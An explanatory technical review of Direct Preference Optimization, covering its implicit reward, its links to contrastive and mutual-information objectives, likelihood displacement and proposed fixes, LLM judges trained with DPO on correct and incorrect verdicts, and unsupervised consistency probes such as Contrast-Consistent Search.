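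The original DPO experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated the DPO model's summary above a human-written one about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a model trained with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons.

### Using the policy as a judge

$\hat r$ is called the implicit reward. To rank several answers to one prompt, a developer computes each answer's log-probability under the policy and under the reference model, subtracts the second from the first, and picks the answer with the largest difference. This requires both models, but no extra output layer or written verdict. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, these log-ratios can represent any reward function up to a constant for each prompt. Scores for different prompts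 are therefore not comparable, as with ordinary reward models.

The implicit reward can rank answers differently from the policy's log-probabilities. Suppose answer A has a log-probability of $-40$ under the policy and $-42$ under the reference model, while answer B has $-20$ and $-17$. The policy is far more likely to write B, which may just be shorter, but the log-ratios are $+2$ for A and $-3$ for B, so the implicit reward ranks A first. The implicit reward measures how preference training changed an answer's probability, and subtracting the reference model's log-probability removes most of the advantage of short or common phrases.

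### The link to InfoNCE, and several rejected answers

The Bradley-Terry loss is InfoNCE with one negative, and so is the DPO loss. In DPO, the similarity score is the log-ratio and $\beta$ is the inverse temperature, so $\beta = 0.1$ corresponds to a temperature of 10.

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, reach the same result starting from contrastive learning. They consider $K$ answers to a prompt, one drawn from the ideal policy $\pi^*$ and the rest from the reference model, and train a classifier to identify the one from $\pi^*$. If each answer has a numerical reward $r_i$, the probability that it came from $\pi^*$ is proportional to $e^{r_i/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is a temperature. Their loss, InfoNCA, trains the implicit rewards to match these probabilities. With two answers, as $\alpha$ approaches zero, the probability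 of the higher-reward answer approaches one and the loss becomes the DPO loss. The derivation assumes that the answers in the data come from the reference model, which is often untrue of public datasets.

This link lets developers use more than two answers to each instruction. UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 instructions, has four answers to each, graded by GPT-4. DPO usually uses only the best answer and one other. Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on all four. It scored 7.63 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by GPT-4, compared with 7.34 for DPO, and human raters preferred its answers to the DPO model's 56.9% of the time. But pairing the best answer with each of the other three and running ordinary DPO raised that preference rate to 58.1%, although the MT-Bench score was lower, at 7.22. The extra answers seem to help a little, but the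 evidence that they need a special loss is weaker.

If the data record only which answer is best, the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two candidates, gives the appropriate loss. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) writes it in a form equivalent to

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{\hat r_c}}{e^{\hat r_c} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\hat r_i}},$$

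where $\hat r_1, \dots, \hat r_N$ are the implicit rewards of the rejected answers. The constant $Z(x)$ still cancels, and with $N = 1$ the loss is DPO. Adding a second rejected answer with a log-ratio of $+1$ to the earlier example gives implicit rewards of 0.2, $-0.3$ and 0.1, and a loss of 0.92. The push on the new answer has a weight of 0.36 and the push on the old one 0.24, because training concentrates on the rejected answers that the model currently rates highest. *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2024) applies the same idea to recommender systems and credits this weighting with making training more effective and stable.

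*Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposes an extension of DPO to multiple rejected answers that subtracts the sum of their implicit rewards from the chosen answer's. With two rejected answers, one copy of $\beta \log Z(x)$ is left over, so the cancellation that justified DPO fails. Lowering all three log-ratios by the same amount would also reduce this loss, so it rewards the policy for making every answer in the data less likely. The paper leaves this version for future work and uses ordinary DPO in its experiments.

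### The mutual-information reading

Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, make a more ambitious claim: that RLHF and DPO both maximise mutual information between the policy and a model that writes preferred answers. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. It is zero if the two are independent and never negative. Since it is hard to compute, researchers often use the Donsker-Varadhan lower bound,

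$$I(Y;Z) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{joint}}[T] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{independent}}\left[e^{T}\right],$$

where the critic $T$ is any function that scores pairs of values. The first average is over pairs that really occur together, and the second is over pairs drawn independently. The better the critic separates the two, the tighter the bound.

Lv and colleagues assume that chosen answers come from one model and rejected answers from another, and that each model is the reference model reweighted by the exponential of a reward. They estimate the bound from one chosen and one rejected answer, which gives $\log \sigma(T_c - T_r)$. Restricting the critic to a multiple of the policy's log-ratio produces the DPO objective.

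The algebra leads to DPO, but the interpretation is doubtful. In the paper's appendix, the joint distribution consists of prompts from the dataset and answers from the chosen-answer model. The policy affects neither, so the data fix the mutual information and training can only improve the critic. The bound is also uninformative, since $\log \sigma(T_c - T_r)$ is always negative and mutual information is at least zero. A more modest reading still holds, in which DPO trains the policy's log-ratio to distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones.

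Lv and colleagues also conclude that RLHF cannot give a model abilities that its base model lacks, because reweighting leaves an answer with zero probability at zero. This follows directly from the formula for $\pi^*$ and does not require mutual information. The conclusion has little bearing on real models, which give almost every text some tiny probability. If a model has an ability whenever it gives a correct answer nonzero probability, nearly all real models can already solve nearly everything.

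The paper's main practical product is Mutual Information Optimisation (MIO), a replacement for DPO that uses a different estimator and is meant to keep chosen answers from becoming less likely.

### When a preference loss equals the SimCLR loss

SimCLR, a contrastive method for images, treats two altered copies of one picture as a positive pair and other pictures as negatives. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a Bradley-Terry preference loss can take the same form. Its tasks are simulated walking, navigation and robotic manipulation. A network first learns an embedding of states and actions without rewards, and people then compare two short stretches of behaviour.

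The result needs two conditions. The reward must be linear in the embedding, and the embedding's components must be orthonormal, meaning uncorrelated and of equal scale over the dataset. Let $z^+$ and $z^-$ be the average embeddings of the preferred and the other stretch. The preference loss is then

$$-\log \frac{e^{z \cdot z^+}}{e^{z \cdot z^+} + e^{z \cdot z^-}},$$

where $z$ is a vector that tells the pretrained policy which task to perform. Training moves $z$ towards the behaviour that people preferred.

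The loss has this form mainly because the score is linear in the features. A reward model with frozen features $f$ and a score of $w \cdot f$ has a loss of the same form, with the weights $w$ in place of $z$. Orthonormality makes those weights equal to the vector that the policy takes as input, so no separate reward model is needed. The method's pretraining enforces orthonormality only approximately.

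With the embedding frozen, the search is easier because $z$ has a few hundred dimensions and the loss is convex in it, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Yang and colleagues report that their full method, which also fine-tunes the embedding, matched or beat earlier ones with substantially fewer preference labels. The result does not carry over directly to DPO, where training changes the whole network and the implicit reward is not linear in any fixed embedding.

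### How the chosen answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios. If the log-ratios in the first example were $-5$ and $-10$ instead of $+2$ and $-3$, the margin would still be 0.5 and the loss 0.47, even though the policy would be about 150 times less likely than the reference model to write the chosen answer. Lowering both scores by the same amount changes nothing for an ordinary reward model, but lowering both log-ratios for a policy means that other answers, which may appear nowhere in the data, have become more likely.

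Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and show that it can happen with a single prompt and one-word answers. They trained small models to prefer "No" to "Never" as a reply to a statement. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely instead.

This happens because of how a language model picks its next word. It compares an internal vector, the hidden state, with a stored vector for every word, and gives higher probability to words that match. A DPO update moves the hidden state in the direction $W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}$, the difference between the two words' vectors. Whatever the two words share, including their negative meaning, largely cancels out, so the remaining difference can point towards "Yes".

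For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the hidden states. Let $H_c$ and $H_r$ be the sums of the hidden states over the chosen and the rejected answer. The score is

$$\text{CHES} = H_c \cdot H_r - \lVert H_c \rVert^2,$$

and a higher value predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs with increasing scores, and the falls followed the order of the scores exactly. Simply counting how many edits separate the two texts did not predict the falls. So pairs with similar features, which give a reward model weak updates, can actively harm a policy. This is a particular concern in repeated self-training, where the two answers in a pair may grow more alike.

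In the most worrying experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse dangerous requests, using pairs of its own answers, with refusals preferred to compliance. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, and a reward model ranked them. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Bad labels do not seem to explain this, because choosing the preferred refusal at random gave similar results.

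Displacement also affects how the policy judges answers. In the OLMo example, the probability of "No" falls from 0.85 to 0.01, so its log-ratio is about $-4.4$, while any word that gained probability has a positive log-ratio. The implicit reward would therefore rank "Yes" above "No", even though "No" was the chosen answer in training.

The probability of chosen answers sometimes stays above its starting point. *ACPO* (2026), which trains models on images and text, reports that under DPO the implicit reward of chosen answers rose briefly and then declined to about $+2$, while that of rejected answers reached $-25$. Nearly all of the margin of 27 came from suppressing rejected answers. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers fell on test data as well as on the training pairs.

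### Proposed repairs

The simplest repair is to remove the harmful pairs. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores, DPO raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Another common repair is to add a supervised term that rewards a high probability for the chosen answer. This also prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised refusals more.

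Bounding the margin does not prevent displacement. The IPO variant replaces the sigmoid loss with the squared distance between the log-ratio gap and a target of $1/(2\beta)$, which is 5 when $\beta = 0.1$. This stops the margin from growing forever, but log-ratios of $-5$ and $-10$ for the preferred and rejected responses meet the target just as $+2$ and $-3$ do. Razin and colleagues found displacement with IPO too.

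Chen and colleagues instead score each answer on its own. Their pairwise loss, NCA, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}} = -\log \sigma(\hat r_c) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-\hat r_c) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-\hat r_r).$$

The first term raises the chosen answer's implicit reward, and the second lowers it with half the weight. The two balance at $\hat r_c = \log 2 \approx 0.69$, so the loss raises a chosen answer's probability above its reference value, but only up to a point. It also distinguishes the two cases that DPO treats as equal, with a loss of 1.27 for log-ratios of $+2$ and $-3$, and 1.37 for $-5$ and $-10$. On eight reasoning, coding and mathematics benchmarks, a Mixtral 8×7B model averaged 56.3% before preference training, 50.1% after DPO and 57.9% after NCA. Chen and colleagues suggest that the difference matters most where few answers are correct, and that DPO may be fine for tasks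 like summarisation.

The MIO loss, which Lv and colleagues derive from mutual information, has the same formula as the NCA loss when $\beta = 1$. Their paper nevertheless lists the two as separate methods with different scores. For example, NCA scored 37.7% on the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K and 18.5% on the algebra benchmark AQuA-RAT, while MIO scored 40.2% and 24.8%. Since the losses have the same form, the gaps must come from settings such as $\beta$ or from chance. DPO scored 36.5% and 19.7%. Averaged over the two benchmarks, MIO leads DPO by about 4.4 points, which is no more than its lead over NCA, essentially the same method.

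Another way to address displacement is to change the penalty for diverging from the reference model. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the Kullback-Leibler divergence with other measures, each defined by a function $f(t)$ of the ratio $t = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. To resist displacement, $f$ must have its minimum at $t \ge 1$. Ordinary DPO does not meet this condition, because its function, $f(t) = t \log t$, is lowest at $t \approx 0.37$. The paper proves that the condition is necessary but not that it is sufficient, although the loss it proposes did reduce displacement in experiments.

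Keeping the chosen answer's probability up does not guarantee a better model. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B eight times on questions about financial filings. The training used DPO with log-probabilities averaged over answer length, plus a supervised term. The chosen answers' implicit reward stayed flat, as intended, and more than 96% of the margin came from suppressing rejected answers. Accuracy at extracting facts barely changed, but accuracy at sorting requests into five categories fell by 30 percentage points. The sorting task required only a label, while most of the preference pairs rewarded long analytical answers. Yuan did not run a version without the supervised term, so the experiment cannot show what caused the drop in accuracy.

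In the best controlled comparison, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 alternatives, including several designed to protect the chosen answer, with five runs each. None of the alternatives scored significantly higher than plain DPO on GSM8K after correction for multiple comparisons. However, five runs per method could easily miss a gain of two or three points, and the rankings changed with model size. SimPO, which drops the reference model, was significantly worse than DPO at 1.5 billion parameters but slightly better at 7 billion. Even so, the choice of loss seems to matter less than many papers proposing new ones suggest.

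An easy precaution is to track the chosen answers' log-ratios during training. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) tests 16 DPO configurations for tool-using agents and reports that a positive chosen log-ratio was a better guide to which version of the model to keep than the margin or the accuracy on pairs.

### Pairs from any source, including wrong ones

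The DPO loss is the same no matter who or what decided which answer was better. A classifier labeled the pairs in the sentiment experiment by Rafailov and colleagues, and GPT-4 graded the answers in UltraFeedback. Con-J uses the same loss to train a judge that writes its verdicts, with the correct verdict as the chosen answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer.

Zhu and colleagues used no labels. They asked LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, the same question about an original image and a distorted copy. They treated the answer about the original as chosen and the answer about the copy as rejected, and discarded pairs with identical answers. Training on about 8,000 of these pairs raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on the MM-Vet benchmark from 30.5 to 37.2. Moderate noise worked better than strong noise, probably because it produced wrong answers that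 were harder to reject.

Mirroring the image also raised the score, to 33.7. A mirrored image often supports an equally good answer, though, so many of those labels may have been arbitrary. The trained models also wrote longer answers, and part of the gain could come from GPT-4, which grades MM-Vet, favoring length. Repeating the training with the chosen and rejected answers assigned at random would show how much the labels contributed.

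DPO fits the labels it receives, even when they are wrong. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that, to a close approximation, a training step raises an answer's probability when its win rate in the data exceeds the win rate the current model implies, and lowers it otherwise. If three quarters of the labels for a comparison favour the wrong answer, training widens the margin in its favour until the model also gives it a 75% chance of winning. At $\beta = 0.1$, that is a log-ratio gap of about 11. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so there is no such stopping point, and a single wrong label can keep widening the gap.

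Wrong labels also receive extra weight. If the labels in the first example were swapped, the margin would be $-0.5$, the loss 0.97 and the gradient weight 0.62 instead of 0.38. The weight is largest where the model disagrees with the label, whether the model or the label is wrong. As the model improves, more of its strongest updates will come from mislabeled pairs.

As with a reward model, reversing every label in the dataset would not be detectable from the loss. For any policy $\pi_\theta$ that fits the original pairs, the policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^2/\pi_\theta$ has log-ratios with the opposite sign, up to a constant for each prompt. It therefore fits the reversed pairs with the same margins and the same loss.

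## Judges trained on their own right and wrong verdicts

The DPO loss accepts any two replies to the same prompt, so the chosen and rejected texts can be verdicts about a pair of answers. *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this to train Con-J, a judge that gives reasons for its verdicts. A model compares two answers several times, human preference labels show which verdicts are correct, and DPO trains the model to prefer the correct verdicts to the incorrect ones.

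Con-J and similar methods still rely on people to decide which answer is better, so they serve as the labeled baseline for methods that avoid human labels. The Self-Taught Evaluator and J1 also learn from a model's sampled verdicts, but check them against constructed answer pairs rather than human labels.

### How Con-J builds its pairs

In one of Ye and colleagues' examples, the question is how tall a rectangular prism is if its volume is 96 cubic decimeters and its base is 16 square decimeters. Answer 1 is 6 decimeters and Answer 2 is 5. The judge's prompt contains the question, both answers and an instruction to write an explanation and the number of the better answer. The correct verdict is Answer 1, and the explanation might point out the calculation error in Answer 2.

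The starting model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, writes eight verdicts on each pair of answers, and these form up to four pairs of verdicts. Verdicts without a clear choice count as incorrect, including those that reach the 512-token limit. When Ye and colleagues did not count these as incorrect, the judge's verdicts kept getting longer during training.

If all eight verdicts pick the same answer, there is nothing to contrast. The team therefore adds two hinted prompts. One tells the model that the better answer is better and asks for the reasons, and the other tells it that the worse answer is better. These prompts produce a correct and an incorrect verdict for any pair of answers. The published algorithm uses them for every pair, not only those with unanimous verdicts. Without the hints, accuracy fell from 72.4% to 61.3% on creative writing, from 85.0% to 77.4% on mathematics and from 70.1% to 68.2%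 on code.

Let $p$ be the ordinary prompt without a hint, $v_c$ a correct verdict and $v_r$ an incorrect one. The loss is the DPO loss on these two verdicts plus a supervised term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(v_c, v_r \mid p) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(v_c \mid p).$$

Both answers are now part of the prompt, so training does not directly make either of them more likely. The human label only determines which verdict is $v_c$.

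The supervised term is meant to prevent likelihood displacement. Without it, accuracy on mathematics fell from 85.0% to 81.3%, while accuracy on the other two subjects hardly changed. The implicit reward of correct verdicts also fell furthest in mathematics, to −2.37, which fits the displacement explanation. But the term's weight, $\alpha$, is only $10^{-6}$. At the common setting of $\beta = 0.1$, DPO initially raises the likelihood of the correct verdict with a weight of 0.05, 50,000 times as large. Such a small term seems unlikely to add almost four points, so chance differences between training runs may explain some of the gap.

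For unanimous verdicts, the DPO baseline in *J4R* (2025) drops the reasoning and trains on the choice alone. This may be safer than using hints, because reasons written to fit a known conclusion can generalize badly. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) trained a judge to imitate such reasons. The judge did well on held-out data from the training dataset, but worse than the untrained model on RewardBench. Ye and colleagues tested the effect of hints only on their own three datasets, so their ablation does not rule out the same problem.

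### Comparison with a scalar reward model

Ye and colleagues trained Con-J and an ordinary reward model from the same starting model, on about 120,000 labeled comparisons for creative writing and 50,000 each for mathematics and code. Con-J scored 72.4% on creative writing, and the reward model scored 69.4%. The differences on mathematics (85.0% and 84.8%) and code (70.1% and 69.4%) were not statistically significant. The published paper reports that Con-J outperforms the reward model, but an earlier version with the same numbers, *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024), called the two comparable, which seems fairer.

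The written reasons do not explain the gain on creative writing. A version of Con-J that outputs only the number of the better answer scored 72.6%, 84.1% and 71.0%, about the same as the full version. For this version, the DPO part of the loss simplifies to

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta(\ell - \ell_{\text{ref}})\right),$$

where $\ell$ is the log-odds that the judge gives to the correct choice and $\ell_{\text{ref}}$ the log-odds from the starting model. This is very close to a reward model that reads both answers at once, except that it reuses the language model's word probabilities and needs no new output layer. The gain may come from that, or from differences in training settings such as batch size and learning rate.

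Reasoning may help a judge more when the test differs from its training data. Mahan and colleagues trained judges on UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning problems. On held-out UltraInteract problems, Bradley-Terry reward models reached about 94% and a reasoning judge trained with DPO reached 90.2%. On RewardBench's reasoning section, the Bradley-Terry model did worse than guessing, while the reasoning judge reached 87.2%, though the judge had the advantage of a majority vote over 32 sampled verdicts.

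### Training data biased by format or length

Ye and colleagues also tested whether reasons protect a judge from irrelevant patterns in its training data. They used mathematics questions, each with a correct preferred answer and an incorrect alternative, and altered a share of the training pairs. To create a format bias, they had GPT-4o rewrite correct answers in everyday language and incorrect ones in formal mathematical language. To create a length bias, they had it restate the correct answer and appended the restatement to that answer. A judge could then pick the winner by style or length without checking the mathematics. One test set reversed the pattern, and another left the answers unaltered.

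Con-J was more robust to biased training data than the scalar reward model. On the reversed tests, it also clearly beat the version without reasons when the format bias affected more than 20% of training pairs or the length bias affected more than 33%.

The versions of Con-J with and without reasons had similar average accuracy on the unaltered test set, but they made different mistakes. After training with the length bias in every pair, the version without reasons was right 83.0% of the time when the correct answer was the longer one and 47.1% of the time when it was not. With reasons, the figures were 68.0% and 58.7%. Reasons therefore reduced the effect of length from 36 points to 9, but they also lowered accuracy when the correct answer was longer.

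Ye and colleagues suggest that shortcuts in the labels have less influence on a judge that gives reasons, because it has to learn to predict a whole explanation as well as the final number. The explanations also come from the starting model, which probably discusses calculations more often than length when it compares mathematical answers.

Con-J also retains more of the starting model's judgments than the scalar model does. When a third of the training pairs contained the format bias, the untrained model had been right on 85.6% of the cases where Con-J later beat the scalar model, and on 49.8% of the cases where Con-J lost. This helps protect Con-J from biased labels, but a judge trained this way may also learn less from correct labels that contradict its earlier judgments.

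The ablation supports the claim that reasons protect against these two biases. The result may not extend beyond mathematics, because a mathematical explanation can point to a definite error.

### SFR-Judge and its 680,000 pairs

*Direct Judgement Preference Optimization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea on a larger scale, using 680,000 preference pairs to train three judges, called SFR-Judge, with 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters. The labels come from 17 human-annotated datasets and five synthetic ones. Besides comparing two answers, the judges learn to grade a single answer and to answer yes-or-no questions about it. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote 20 verdicts per prompt for all three judges, so only the largest, which started from that model, learned from its own verdicts.

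Reasoned verdicts make up 70% of the pairs. Another 15% are bare verdicts, which the researchers added because only a few words in a long verdict determine the choice. In the last 15%, the judge reconstructs the original answers from an evaluation of them. The real answers are the chosen text, and a weaker model's attempt is the rejected text. Removing the bare verdicts lowered the 8B judge's average on seven comparison benchmarks from 80.9% to 76.3%. Removing the reconstruction task lowered it only to 80.3%.

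When the 8B judge skipped the reasons at test time, its score on comparisons fell by less than one point, which matches the Con-J result. When it graded single answers, however, its correlation with reference ratings fell from 0.68 to 0.58. Reasons seem to help more when the judge has no second answer to compare with.

Con-J averaged 75.5% on the same seven benchmarks, 5.4 points below the 8B SFR-Judge. Much of the gap comes from PreferenceBench, which closely resembles some of SFR-Judge's training data. On the other six benchmarks, the gap is about 3.4 points. That is a modest improvement given that SFR-Judge used far more data than the public version of Con-J, which was trained on only 80,000 labeled comparisons. The two judges also started from different models, so the difference in data may not explain the whole gap.

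### What the wrong verdicts add

A simpler method discards the incorrect verdicts and trains the judge to imitate the correct ones. Ye and colleagues argue that this teaches the judge too little about when a verdict applies. "Answer 1 has logical errors, so the better answer is 2" is correct for some prompts, and the same sentence with the numbers swapped is correct for others. Imitation can make both sentences more likely without teaching the judge which one fits a given prompt. In DPO, wording that correct and incorrect verdicts share largely cancels out, so the update concentrates on what differs.

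Several teams have measured the difference. STaR-DPO, the judge from Mahan and colleagues, is trained here on UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels. DeCert, from *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026), trains on HelpSteer3, a set of human-annotated comparisons introduced in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025).

| Judge and test | Untrained | Correct verdicts only | With rejected verdicts |
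|---|---|---|---|
| Con-J, creative writing | 53.6% | 54.6% | 72.4% |
| Con-J, mathematics | 63.4% | 64.2% | 85.0% |
| Con-J, code | 61.7% | 63.5% | 70.1% |
| SFR-Judge-8B, seven benchmarks | 71.3% | 73.2% | 80.9% |
| STaR-DPO, UltraFeedback | 67.8% | 67.4% | 73.9% |
| DeCert with Llama-3.1-8B, HelpSteer3 | 63.9% | 70.1% | 73.0% |
| DeCert with Qwen3-8B, HelpSteer3 | 65.2% | 68.5% | 71.5% |

Training on rejected verdicts beat imitation alone in every case, by 3 to 21 points. The largest gains, from Con-J, may be overstated. Ye and colleagues list a single learning rate for Con-J, $5 \times 10^{-7}$, while *J4R* used that rate for DPO and one 20 times higher for imitation. If Con-J's imitation variant used the lower rate, it may have learned too slowly. Imitation did best in DeCert, where the model copied verdicts from a pool that included GPT-4o's. When SFR-Judge graded single answers, imitation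 raised the correlation from 0.55 to 0.66, and DPO added only 0.02.

The source of the wrong verdicts also matters. In an earlier version of SFR-Judge, Wang, Xu and colleagues took the wrong verdicts from an 8B model instead of the 70B model that generated the correct ones. Accuracy on comparisons fell from 78.8% to 77.6%, and the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped fell from 85.9% to 80.7%. When the correct and wrong verdicts come from different models, a judge can partly learn to recognize the weaker model's text. Sampling both from one model avoids this.

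### Correct verdicts with bad reasons

Random guessing picks the better of two answers half the time, so sorting verdicts by their final choice puts many bad explanations among the chosen examples. In one of Con-J's test cases, soldiers who have to lay 2,000 meters of line average 350 meters a day for the first three days. The question is how much they must lay on each of the last two days. Con-J correctly picked the answer of 475 meters over 700, but its explanation called the wrong answer "straightforward and accurate".

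As training progressed, Con-J's explanations became more correct but agreed less often with its verdicts, according to GPT-4o's ratings. A smaller study with six graduate students found the same pattern, though the drop in agreement was slight. Ye and colleagues suspect that training on the final choice improves the choice faster than the reasoning. A mismatch can still serve as a warning sign, because Con-J was right only 59.9% of the time when its explanation and verdict did not clearly agree, compared with 85.0% overall.

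DeCert is designed to correct this by using language models to score each explanation on whether its claims are true, cover the important differences and support the verdict. When all sampled verdicts are correct, the best-explained one becomes the chosen example and the worst-explained the rejected one. These extra pairs raised the share of comparisons that a Llama judge got right in both answer orders from 46.7% to 52.9% on the benchmark RM-Bench, and from 39.1% to 42.6% on JudgeBench. Humans still label the choices, but any bias in how the models score explanations can pass into the judge.

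### Learning from the raters' explanations

HelpSteer3 also contains a sentence or two from the human raters about why they preferred an answer. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, use these explanations directly. One model plays two roles. As the student, it sees the prompt and the two answers and writes a verdict. As the teacher, it also sees the human explanation $z$ and predicts each next word of the student's verdict. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's:

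$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s_t, z)\right),$$

where $s_t$ is everything the student has seen and written before word $t$, and the teacher's side stays fixed during each update. This loss has no rejected verdict and is not contrastive. The human explanation provides the direction, and it can do so at each word instead of once per verdict. In one example, the student was about to judge a story on originality, but the rater had stressed verifiable facts, so the teacher gave more weight to words such as "Correctness" and "Fidelity".

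Hong and colleagues found that it helps to drop 70% of the word positions from training. They measure how much the explanation reduces the model's uncertainty at each position, then drop the positions with the largest reductions. They suggest that these positions teach the judge to memorize particular phrases, while the others let it consider several relevant criteria.

They compared this with Dr. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that also learns from the model's right and wrong verdicts, by rewarding correct ones. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, average accuracy over RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 was 80.3% for Dr. GRPO, 80.2% for learning from explanations at every position and 82.5% for learning only at selected positions. The gains over Dr. GRPO were largest where the criteria are less clear-cut, such as RM-Bench's chat questions, where accuracy rose from 74.1% to 80.5%. Dr.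 GRPO remained ahead on RewardBench 2's mathematics questions, with 87.4% compared with 84.2%. The advantage of selection may be somewhat overstated, because dropping 70% of positions was the best of the fractions the team compared on these same benchmarks. Dropping 50% gave an average of only 80.7%.

Hong and colleagues did not test DPO on pairs of verdicts, so it is unclear how their method compares with Con-J's. After removing ties, multilingual examples and duplicates from HelpSteer3, they found that 918 of about 1,553 validation examples also appeared in the training data. Unless Sun and colleagues removed such overlaps, DeCert's scores on HelpSteer3 may be too high, and its results on RM-Bench and JudgeBench are better evidence.

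## Labels from consistency: contrast-consistent methods and Internal Coherence Maximization

Con-J uses human labels to sort verdicts into right and wrong, then learns from the sorted verdicts. Consistency methods try to sort verdicts without human labels, relying on the fact that correct verdicts cannot contradict one another.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). The method is meant to recover what a language model has learned about the truth of a statement even when its output is false, for example because it imitates a common misconception. CCS therefore ignores the output and uses the model's activations, the internal vectors the network computes as it processes a text.

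Each yes-no question $q_i$ gives two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x_i^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x_i^-$). The model processes both, and CCS takes the activations at the last token of each. The most obvious difference between these two vectors is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector and the average "No" vector from every "No" vector. A probe, which is a small classifier on top of the frozen model, then turns each normalised vector $\tilde\phi(x)$ into a probability that the statement is true, $p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot \tilde\phi(x) + b)$. Training changes only $\theta$ and $b$, to minimise

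$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CCS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\left[p(x_i^+) - \left(1 - p(x_i^-)\right)\right]^2 + \min\left\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\right\}^2\right).$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that gave 0.5 to everything would satisfy it, so the second term penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to zero. Four possible outputs for one question show how the terms work together:

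| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The loss penalises indecision and contradiction, but it is the same whether the probe marks "cats are mammals" as true and "cats are not mammals" as false, or the reverse. Training therefore divides the questions into two groups without identifying which group has the answer "yes". Burns and colleagues scored both ways of naming the groups against the correct answers and reported the better result. They note that conjunctions could in principle identify the groups without labels. Joining one statement from each group with "and" produces a false statement, so the group in which the probe places it should be the false one.

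Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. They left one model out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten. For the other five, average accuracy was 71.2% for CCS, 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers, and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. CCS was also less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. In another test, they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This supports the idea that activations can hold correct information that is missing from the output, although the evidence comes from one model.

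### Contrast-Consistent Ranking

A judge usually has to rank answers, which CCS does not do directly. *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) extends CCS to tasks such as ordering countries by size or product reviews by stance. The simplest version applies CCS to questions like "Is Russia larger than China?", but the number of questions grows with the square of the number of items, and yes-or-no answers do not show how far apart two items are.

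Stoehr and colleagues therefore give the model one item at a time, as in "The size of China is", followed by a blank. The probe turns the activations at the blank into a score $s$ between 0 and 1. For two items A and B and a margin $m$, one of their losses is

$$\min\left(\max(0,\; s_A - s_B + m),\; \max(0,\; s_B - s_A + m)\right).$$

An ordinary max-margin loss has only one of the inner terms, and a label determines which one. Here the loss takes the smaller one, so the expression simplifies to $\max(0,\, m - |s_A - s_B|)$. It pushes the scores of any two items at least $m$ apart, in either direction. With a margin of 0.2, scores of 0.7 and 0.6 give a loss of 0.1 whichever item has the higher score.

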